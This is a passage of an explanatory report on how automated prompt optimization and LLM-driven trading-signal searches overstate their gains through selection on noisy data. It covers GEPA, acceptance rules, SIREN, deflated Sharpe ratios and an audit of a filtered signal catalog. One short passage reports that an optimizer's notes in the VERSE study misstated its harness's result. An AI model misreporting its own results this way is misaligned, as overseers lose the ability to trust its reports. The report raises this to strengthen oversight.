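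| Task | Validation examples | Gain on validation set | Gain on held-out data | Held-out gain ÷ validation gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 | 0.41 |
| Questions | 64 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 0.77 |
| Questions | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 | 1.12 |
| Banking messages | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 0.16 |
| Banking messages | 64 | 11.2 | 1.3 | 0.12 |
| Banking messages | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 0.18 |

Larger validation sets removed most of the exaggeration on both tasks. The ratio stayed low for banking messages because so little real gain was possible. Larger sets did not produce better prompts, perhaps because every evaluation counted toward the same budget. GEPA collected 91 prompts with 16 validation examples but only nine with 256.

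A company usually starts with a prompt that already works fairly well. When Hu and Tang started GEPA from a good prompt with 16 validation examples, the validation scores implied a gain of 25.0 points on each of two tasks. The real gains were 1.6 points for questions and 4.1 for banking messages. The gains published in *GEPA* aren't inflated this way, because they were measured on separate test data.

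### Lock-in

Reusing the same examples also causes what Hu and Tang call lock-in. Suppose the current prompt has a true accuracy of 70% but scored 80% on the selection set by luck. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 75% and average luck scores 75%, so the loop rejects it. Anyone who reads the log may conclude that the diagnosis behind the rewrite was mistaken, even though the rewrite was an improvement. A smaller improvement is enough for acceptance if the rewrite resembles the current prompt closely enough to share its luck.

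The evidence suggests lock-in but is not conclusive. In runs where the researchers scored every rewrite on held-out data, the share that looked like improvements on the selection set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20, while the share that did better on held-out data fell only from 50% to 16%. But most of the late improvements that the loop missed were smaller than 1.8 points, within the held-out measurement's error, so they may not have been real.

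Drawing new selection examples every round would remove the barrier. In the one setting where Hu and Tang tried this, the final gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 when the loop reused its examples. The loop with new examples accepted twice as many rewrites, and a larger share of them did harm. This is weak evidence, with only three runs per version, but a lucky prompt may also keep the loop from accepting bad rewrites.

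### Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite

Hu and Tang compared the usual rule, which they call greedy, with three stricter ones. The table gives the average real gain in points on the question task, with 16 selection examples and eight runs per entry.

| Rule | When the loop keeps the best rewrite | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | It scores higher than the current prompt | 13.7 | 14.0 |
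| McNemar test | Its advantage is statistically significant | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| Select-then-confirm | It wins on half the examples and also beats the current prompt on the other half | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Bayes gate | Its gain is still positive after shrinkage based on earlier runs | 12.4 | 11.5 |

The McNemar test accepted only three rewrites in these 16 runs, so it rejected most of the real improvements. Across all four combinations of model and task, the Bayes gate ended 2.1 points below greedy and select-then-confirm 1.6 points below, but neither difference was statistically significant.

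The Bayes gate did better than greedy when the researchers judged single decisions on new examples, by 0.77 points per decision with 16 examples. This was mainly because it accepted fewer rewrites, 8% instead of 44%. Almost the same share of accepted rewrites did harm under each rule, 59% for the gate and 58% for greedy. Passing the stricter rule was therefore not much better evidence that a rewrite helped.

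Since changing the rule achieved little, Hu and Tang recommend a better final measurement. Near the end of the run, they scored the starting prompt and the current prompt on 64 examples that the loop had never used for selection. In loops with 16 selection examples, this removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. Shrinking each accepted gain used no extra examples and removed most of the average bias, but left a typical error of 10.7 points. Even an error of 5.7 points is about as large as the average real gain in these runs, so measuring a gain of a few points takes several hundred examples.

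### A correction for adaptive benchmarking

Adaptive benchmarking means using test examples to search for a better prompt and then reporting a score on them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, proposed a correction for it in May 2026, called SIREN. It begins when the search is over:

1. Freeze a shortlist of the prompts that the search produced.
2. Take examples that the search never used, and divide them at random into a scoring part and a held-out part.
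3. Score every prompt on the scoring part, and give higher scorers more weight.
4. Use these weights to average the prompts' scores on the held-out part.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with other random divisions, and average the results.

A bootstrap then produces a confidence interval by randomly reweighting the examples, without rerunning the search. It accounts for how each example can affect both the weights and the held-out scores.

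Xu and colleagues prove that with enough examples, these intervals have the correct error rate. The guarantee also covers several search budgets at once, and comparisons between systems if the researcher chose those comparisons in advance. The proof requires a fixed shortlist, evaluation examples that are independent of the search, and weights that change smoothly with the scores. Picking the top scorer doesn't meet the last condition, because a tiny change in one score can change the winner.

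The guarantee applies to the expected score of this shortlist under this weighting rule, which can differ from the accuracy of the one prompt a company deploys. In the main experiments, the weights are proportional to *e* raised to the power of the score, with scores between 0 and 1. A prompt that scores 80% gets only about a tenth more weight than one that scores 70%, so the result is close to a plain average of the shortlist. A rule that favored high scores more strongly would bring the result closer to the top prompt's score. A company that has already chosen its prompt can instead estimate its accuracy by scoring it on new examples. The guarantee also doesn't cover what a second search would find.

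### Testing the diagnosis

Acceptance by a greedy rule is weak evidence that a rewrite helps. With 5.7 points of noise, a rewrite with no effect has about a 50% chance of scoring higher than the old prompt, ignoring ties, and one that truly adds 2 points has about a 64% chance. For someone who considered these two cases equally likely, acceptance raises the probability of a real gain only from 50% to 56%. The diagnosis is even less certain, because a rewrite can help for reasons unrelated to it.

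Researchers can test the diagnosis separately by corrupting the information behind it. In *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 improve prompts for Llama-2-70B, an older Meta model. In some runs they flipped Llama's answers before showing them to GPT-4, so that GPT-4 was explaining mistakes Llama had not made. On three of four tasks, the resulting prompts did about as well as prompts based on real mistakes, and on the fourth they did slightly worse. GPT-4 also usually gave similar feedback whatever errors it saw, which suggests that it relied on general ideas about the task.

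Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, ran a similar test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but gave the diagnosing model labels that listed wrong answers as correct. In the largest set of runs, the software adopted every rewrite without checking its score, so no filter could make up for bad diagnoses. Accuracy was not significantly lower than with correct labels on any of the three tasks. With 30 runs per version, the test could reliably detect only large effects, so the wrong labels may have reduced accuracy by a smaller amount. Omitting the labels did reduce accuracy on one task, a set of logic puzzles.

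Melcer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that rewrites help mostly through general instructions, such as to reason step by step or answer concisely, and seldom through insights from particular questions. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports a result that fits this explanation. GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on mathematics problems by 5.6 points with a prompt that told the model to output only the final answer in a box after its reasoning.

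Melcer and colleagues also traced one successful rewrite to a false diagnosis. In the logic puzzles, people accuse each other of lying, and the model has to work out whether three of them tell the truth. Sometimes the correct answer for a person is "unknown". The researchers tested each of the eight sections of a high-scoring prompt by removing it and by using it alone. The only section that clearly mattered told the model never to accept "unknown" prematurely, for the false reason that the puzzles always have definite answers.

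That claim came from a grading mistake. The model had answered "unknown" for all three people in a puzzle, and a second model, acting as a critic, said that all three told the truth, although one person's status was impossible to determine. The feedback then generalized the critic's mistake into a rule about all such puzzles. The rule raised accuracy because the model often answered "unknown" and was usually wrong when it did. Feedback based on the true answers typically led to milder and more accurate advice, which the model often failed to follow.

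The diagnosis was therefore right that the model gave up too easily, but wrong about the puzzles. No one could tell from the higher score which claim was true. If the company used this prompt on puzzles where "unknown" was often correct, the model would probably do badly.

### Diagnoses that make predictions

A diagnosis is easier to test if it predicts which examples will change. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 improve a coding agent's harness, which is the prompt, tools and other software around the model. With every edit, GPT-5.4 had to name the root cause of the failures, the tasks the edit should fix and the tasks it might break. These predictions were checked in the next round.

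Over nine rounds, 33.7% of the predicted fixes occurred, and they made up 51.4% of all fixes. For random predictions, the figures were 6.5% and 10.6%. This comparison probably overstates the diagnoses' advantage, because the random predictions appear to be spread over all 89 tasks, while only tasks that the agent was failing could be fixed. The agent initially failed about 30% of its attempts, so random guesses among the failed tasks might be right about 20% of the time. The diagnoses were right more often than that, so they still seem to contain some real information.

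GPT-5.4 was much worse at predicting harm. Only 11.8% of the breakages it predicted happened, and it failed to predict 89% of the breakages that occurred. A rationale for an edit is therefore likely to leave out most of what the edit breaks.

An overall score can hide the examples that a rewrite breaks. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports an experiment on a legal task in which each round of rewriting changed whether the model was right on 5.2 examples on average, but the net gain was only 0.2 examples. When the rewriting model received a list of the examples its last edit had fixed or broken, 3.1 examples changed and the net gain was about the same.

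Predictions are weaker evidence about a single diagnosis if the software validates only whole versions of the harness. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses similar records, called falsifiable contracts, but validates each complete version, or checkpoint, as a whole. An edit based on a wrong diagnosis could therefore survive because other edits in the same version helped. An overseer would have to check each edit's predictions separately.

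An overseer should also take results from the software's logs, not the model's notes. In *VERSE* (2026), the optimizer's notes listed a revised harness as solving 31 of 110 training tasks. The revised harness had solved 37, and 31 was the original harness's result.

*Beneath the Surface* (2026) describes a version of GEPA that saves its reflections, proposed rewrites and score comparisons. These are the records needed to check whether the reflections behind accepted rewrites were true, and whether true ones led to larger gains than false ones, but no published study appears to have checked either.

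The company could run a small version of this test on its own prompt by collecting new complaint emails, having people mark the sarcastic ones, and running the old and new prompts on all of them. If the old prompt missed sarcastic complaints no more often than others, the diagnosis was wrong. If it missed them more often, but the new prompt improved equally on both kinds, the paragraph about sarcasm probably helped for some other reason, such as making the model read every email more carefully.

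## Trading signals kept by a backtest and given an economic explanation

An investor who doubts a trading rule has only one history of prices to test it on, and new prices arrive one day at a time, so the investor can't quickly gather more data the way a company can collect more emails to retest a prompt. Investors have therefore long asked for a second kind of evidence, an economic reason why the rule should make money.

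A trading signal is a number, such as a company's debt divided by its sales, that investors compute for each stock from information available at the time to predict which stocks will do better than others. A backtest applies the signal to past prices. A typical one ranks all stocks by the signal once a year, buys the top tenth, bets against the bottom tenth, and calculates what this would have earned. A common score is the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the standard deviation of the returns. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) points out that this differs from a t-statistic only in scale. A yearly Sharpe ratio of 1 over four years gives a t-statistic of 2, about the usual cutoff for statistical significance.

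Anyone with a computer can try thousands of signals, so some worthless ones will have good backtests. An economic explanation is supposed to help tell them from real ones. One common explanation is risk. The stocks that the signal picks tend to fall when times are bad, so investors hold them only if they earn more on average. Another is mispricing, where investors make a systematic mistake, such as reacting slowly to news, and trading on the signal profits from it. If neither applies, the good backtest is more likely to be luck. But this test works only if worthless signals are hard to explain.

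### Several theories for one signal

Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025), in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, used a computer to search for trading signals and a language model to explain them. They combined items from company accounts into 31,460 signals, then removed duplicates and signals with too few stocks or too short a history. The remaining 17,074 had to pass a series of tests, each at the usual 5% significance level.

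| Test, added to the ones above it | Signals left |
|---|---|
| Significant returns when the backtest sorts stocks into tenths | 7,102 |
| The same with fifths | 1,249 |
| The same with cutoffs based on New York Stock Exchange companies | 808 |
| The same with more weight on larger companies | 640 |
| Significant returns beyond what six known factors explain | 183 |
| Significant returns beyond what closely related published signals explain | 96 |

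If every signal were worthless, about 850 would pass the first test, so luck can't account for most of the 7,102 that did. The number of lucky signals among the final 96 is harder to estimate, because none of the cutoffs adjusts for the number of signals tried. Most of the 96 are also variants of two signals. In the paper's list, 37 are changes in a company's common stock and 22 are changes in its new long-term debt, each divided by a different item.

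GPT-3.5 Turbo then named the signals, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote three papers about each one, 288 in all. The prompt for the introduction asked for three paragraphs on economic mechanisms, with citations. Some names describe something the signal doesn't measure. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo named the change in common stock divided by receivables "Inventory Adjusted Cash Flow", although the formula contains neither inventory nor cash flow. Novy-Marx and Velikov intended the papers partly as a warning about HARKing on an industrial scale, and attributed them to an imaginary author, I. M. Harking.

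The version published in 2026, *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, covers 95 signals. According to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote four papers on each, 380 in total. For each signal, Novy-Marx and Velikov assigned one paper to slow diffusion of information, one to production-based pricing (which starts from companies' investment decisions) and one to consumption-based pricing (which starts from households' spending). They let the model choose the type of theory for the fourth.

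Suppose the signal is current assets divided by earnings, and companies with a high ratio later have higher returns. One paper might attribute this to investors being slow to notice these companies' strengths. Another might argue that the stocks do badly when households cut their spending, so investors demand a higher return for holding them. The model wrote both theories to imply the higher returns, so those returns aren't evidence for one over the other.

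The two theories differ in their other predictions. If investors are slow to notice, the effect should be stronger for companies that few analysts follow and should shrink once many people trade on it. If the stocks are risky, they should do worse than others in recessions, and the extra return should continue even after everyone knows about it. Novy-Marx and Velikov recommend judging economic stories partly by new predictions like these.

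A convincing theory is also weak evidence that a signal is real rather than lucky. Suppose half of the signals that pass a filter are real, and a model can write a convincing theory for 95% of the real ones and 90% of the lucky ones. A convincing theory then raises the chance that a signal is real from 50% to about 51%. To estimate how often a model can write a convincing theory for each kind of signal, an overseer could reverse the direction of some signals, ask the model to explain both versions, and have economists rate the explanations without knowing which version the data supported.

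### Whether signals with theories last longer

Economists' theories might still be useful, since economists are supposed to reject signals that make no sense. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) tested this in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* by comparing about 200 published signals with signals from a simple computer search. The search covered some 29,000 accounting ratios and kept those with a t-statistic above 2 in the same period the published study used. The researchers scaled every signal to earn 1% a month in that period, then measured what it earned afterward.

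The published signals kept 53% of their original return and the mined ones kept 51%. Peer review, including the theory it considered, therefore added only about 0.02 percentage points a month. Signals that the original papers attributed to risk did no better than mined ones and, if anything, did worse. The few with a formal mathematical model also tended to do worse than the rest.

The mined signals kept half their return, which suggests they weren't mostly luck. When Chen and colleagues searched data from 1963 to 1980, the strongest results involved investment, share issues, debt issues and similar themes, some of which economists published only decades later. A search through decades of accounting data seems to find many real patterns on its own, which leaves less for a theory to add. A theory might add more to a search through a few months of daily trades, where luck plays a larger part.

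The comparison also concerns how economists actually used theory in studies published between 1973 and 2016. Novy-Marx and Velikov note that journal reviewers and editors often require an economic story for a new finding. Many of the published theories may therefore have come after the results, as the model's did. The comparison gives little information about theories that made a risky prediction before the results were known.

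### Checking the idea against the formula

*AlphaAgent* (Tang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes its reasons before the backtest. One agent proposes a hypothesis about the market, for example that prices rise after a period in which trading volume grows but the price stays in a narrow range. A second agent describes a signal that would capture this and writes a formula for it. A language model then gives two scores between 0 and 1, one for whether the description validly implements the hypothesis and one for whether the formula matches the description. The system also penalizes formulas that are long or resemble well-known ones.

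The paper's example of a mismatch is a signal described as a measure of liquidity (how easily investors can trade a stock) whose formula contains no trading volume or anything else related to liquidity. A check for such mismatches would probably have caught "Inventory Adjusted Cash Flow". It can establish that a formula matches its description, if the model's judgment is correct.

It can't show that the hypothesis is true or that the signal makes money for the reason given. If the agents had proposed that prices *fall* after such a period and reversed the formula to match, the two scores should have been just as high. Only the backtest distinguishes the two versions, and it does so by their returns, which could have a cause other than the one proposed.

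Also, only the first round's hypothesis comes before any results. The first agent then revises it in light of each round's results, so by the fifth round it may largely describe what worked on the same data.

From 2021 to 2024, AlphaAgent's signals beat a Chinese stock index by 11.0% a year and an American one by 8.7%, after trading costs, and did better than every other method in the comparison. When Tang and colleagues removed the constraints on length, originality and consistency, the share of signals with exceptional returns fell from 29% to 16%. Because they removed all three together, it isn't clear that checking signals against the hypothesis helped. The published formula for the penalty adds the consistency scores to a total that the system minimizes. This would favor signals that don't match the hypothesis, so it is presumably a misprint.

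*Navigating the Alpha Jungle* (Shi, Duan and Li, 2025) describes a system in which a model also states an idea before it writes each formula, but the idea responds to an earlier backtest. The software picks a measure on which an existing formula did poorly, such as stability, and the model suggests how to improve it. A model then reads each formula and its revision history and judges how likely the formula is to be overfitted. That judgment is one of five parts of the formula's score, so in this system a model's opinion does affect which signals survive.

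Agents sometimes use reasons to discard signals without testing them. In *EverMine* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents built portfolios of up to 30 signals for trading cryptocurrencies. The researchers later restored the system to moments when an agent had rejected candidates and recorded why, and tested those candidates. Some would have improved the portfolio, so the agent's reasons for rejecting them were wrong. But in the two batches where the researchers added all the rejected candidates one after another, the final portfolio was slightly worse than the agent's. A signal that helps on its own may add nothing once a similar one is in the portfolio. The agent's rule was therefore sensible overall, even though it misjudged some individual signals.

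### The best of 100 worthless strategies

A check of the hypothesis against the formula takes no account of how many signals the system tried. The best-known correction for that in finance comes from Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*. It compares the winner's Sharpe ratio with the top score expected from luck alone, like the 76% for the best of 20 identical classifiers. For *N* independent strategies with no real value, whose measured Sharpe ratios have variance *V*, this is approximately

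SR₀ = √*V* × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*Ne*))].

Here γ is about 0.577, *e* is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the values below it. For *N* = 100, the two points are 2.33 and 2.68, so the bracket is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or about 2.53. The best of 100 worthless strategies should therefore have a Sharpe ratio about 2.5 standard deviations above zero. If their yearly Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5, which is roughly what luck alone produces over four years, SR₀ is 0.5 × 2.53, or about 1.27.

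The deflated Sharpe ratio converts the winner's lead over SR₀ into a probability. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) gives it as

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − γ₃ SR + ¼(γ₄ − 1) SR²) ),

where *T* is the number of returns, and SR and SR₀ are for a single period, such as a day. The denominator adjusts for returns that don't follow a bell curve. It uses their skewness, γ₃, which measures how lopsided they are, and their kurtosis, γ₄, which measures how often extreme values occur.

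Suppose the winner has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over four years of daily returns that follow a bell curve. If it were the only strategy tried, SR₀ would be zero and the result would be 99.9%. If it were the best of 100 strategies, the result would be 68%, and it would need a Sharpe ratio of about 2.1 to reach the usual standard of 95%.

That standard is stricter than it looks. If all 100 strategies are worthless and independent, the best one exceeds 2.1 only about 0.15% of the time, because the cutoff is set well above the best score expected from luck alone. A cutoff of 1.64 would be enough to keep false alarms at 5%, so a strategy that fails the deflated test may still be good, though the one in the example would fail under either cutoff.

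The result also depends on *N*, which investors often don't know. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) takes *N* from a log of every distinct strategy that a model-driven search evaluated, instead of using an estimate. A raw count can be too high when many trials are variants of each other. If the 100 strategies amounted to ten independent ideas, SR₀ would be about 0.8 instead of 1.27.

*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* had 545 logged trials and only 139 days of test data, so a strategy needed a Sharpe ratio above 0.26 per day, or more than 4 per year, to pass the test. Even a very good strategy would almost certainly have failed. Most of the 545 trials measured something other than a Sharpe ratio, so the count may overstate the number of competing strategies.

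In *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), the correction was part of the search, and the threshold for passing rose as the agent tried more strategies. Of 37 such searches, 36 ended without a strategy that passed. Because the test is strict, these failures don't prove that there was nothing to find. Searches without the correction reported a strategy every time, and a language model could have explained any of those strategies.

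Deflation corrects only for luck. Zhang (2026), in *Hard to Fool*, cites an experiment by Gençay in which no strategy found by a language model survived deflation, but a planted strategy that used future prices passed easily, with a Sharpe ratio of 35.

### A catalog without failures

Testing signals on later data is a good safeguard if someone reports all the results. *Auditing LLM Alpha-Factor Mining* (He, October 2026) examined the files of a project in which language models had searched for trading signals. The project had released a catalog of 1,837 signals, apparently tested on later data, and none had turned from a gain to a loss.

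He found that, before saving the catalog, the software had dropped every signal whose Sharpe ratio on later data was zero or below. Of the 2,016 signals in an earlier file, 368 had lost money on the later data, and none of those 368 was in the catalog. Only 1,037 of the signals in the catalog met the project's stated rule for the original backtest. A rationale for any signal in the catalog could truthfully have included the claim that the signal had kept working on new data, but this would have been no evidence for the signal, because the software had also used the later data to filter the signals.

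He then took a fixed list of 1,047 signals that had passed the original screen and tested all of them on 40 Chinese stocks in 2024 and 2025, keeping every result. He checked whether each signal's ranking of the stocks matched the ranking of their returns over the next five days.

| Outcome | Signals |
|---|---|
| Positive average correlation | 671 |
| Negative average correlation | 252 |
| Too few valid dates | 99 |
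| Formula that the software could not run | 25 |

Of the 923 signals with a score, 27% pointed the wrong way and the other 671 pointed the right way. The median correlation was only 0.015. For comparison, He tested six very simple signals that involved no language model. Trading volume alone had a correlation of 0.023, and so did the price change over the previous 20 days. The comparison isn't exact, since some of the mined signals covered fewer dates, but it gives no reason to credit the agents with skill. Many of the signals also resemble each other, so the 671 successes are not independent.

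The project's comparison of two search methods had a related flaw. The first method's Sharpe ratio of 2.23 was an average over all the signals it kept, while the second method's 2.43 was an average over only the best signal from each round. The second method would probably have scored higher even if the two were equally good.

### A search in which fixed code decides

Zhang (November 2026) describes a loop in which a language model proposes trading rules but has no part in judging them. Each proposal contains a hypothesis, which is a rule in a fixed format that the software can price, and a rationale. Every test is numerical, so a persuasive rationale can't help a rule pass. The software rejects near-copies of earlier rules, logs every trial, and divides past data into three periods for discovery, validation and a final holdout. It can open the holdout only once, even if the run then crashes.

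Zhang reports about two dozen campaigns, some of which used an earlier version of the loop or tested a fixed list of rules. Most produced nothing that passed. The clearest case is a rule for options on QQQ, a fund that tracks large technology and other companies listed on Nasdaq. On Mondays and Tuesdays, the rule was to sell insurance against a fall in the fund that same day if the price was high enough.

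| | Discovery | Validation | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio | 2.94 | 3.34 | 0.26 |
| Profit per trade, as a share of the maximum payout | 5.69% | 4.82% | 0.52% |
| Number of trades | 221 | 43 | 72 |

A model could easily explain this rule, for instance by suggesting that investors overpay for protection after a weekend of news. Before the holdout, the results would have seemed to support that explanation. On the holdout, the rule passed eight of the nine tests but lost money in one half of the period, so the software rejected it. This doesn't prove that the rule is worthless, because an annualized Sharpe ratio measured over the six-month holdout has a standard error of about 1.4, and the true value could still be 2. The validation period's ratio of 3.34, which looked like strong confirmation, has the same standard error.

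In another campaign, the software tested 232 simple rules on eight funds, and four passed the discovery stage. Some were to buy a fund after it had fallen for 20 days, and others were to buy after it had risen for 20 days. Someone who saw only one of these rules could have justified it with a standard theory from finance, either that prices rebound after investors overreact or that they keep rising when investors react too slowly. The rules actually passed because the funds rose during the discovery period, when almost any rule for buying them made money. Three of the rules went on to validation, and none passed. Zhang now reads every rule together with its opposite and, if both pass, counts neither as evidence.

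Two findings passed the tests in their campaigns. The first was that stocks with a larger share of their trading outside public exchanges did worse afterward, in every year from 2021 to 2026. The second came from a campaign that had registered a different hypothesis, that unusual price jumps in single stocks would continue. That hypothesis failed, but the software found that the stocks that fell most on days of a market-wide crash tended to recover. This second result less clearly counts as a prediction made in advance.

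Zhang also tested an explanation by checking a prediction that followed from it. Selling one-day insurance against a fall in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, had been profitable in both the discovery and validation periods. If the losses came from turbulent markets, a seller should do better by staying out on the day after a large move. Staying out made the results worse. The losses came on the first day of a shock, which usually followed a calm day. By the next day, the price of insurance had risen and selling it was most profitable.
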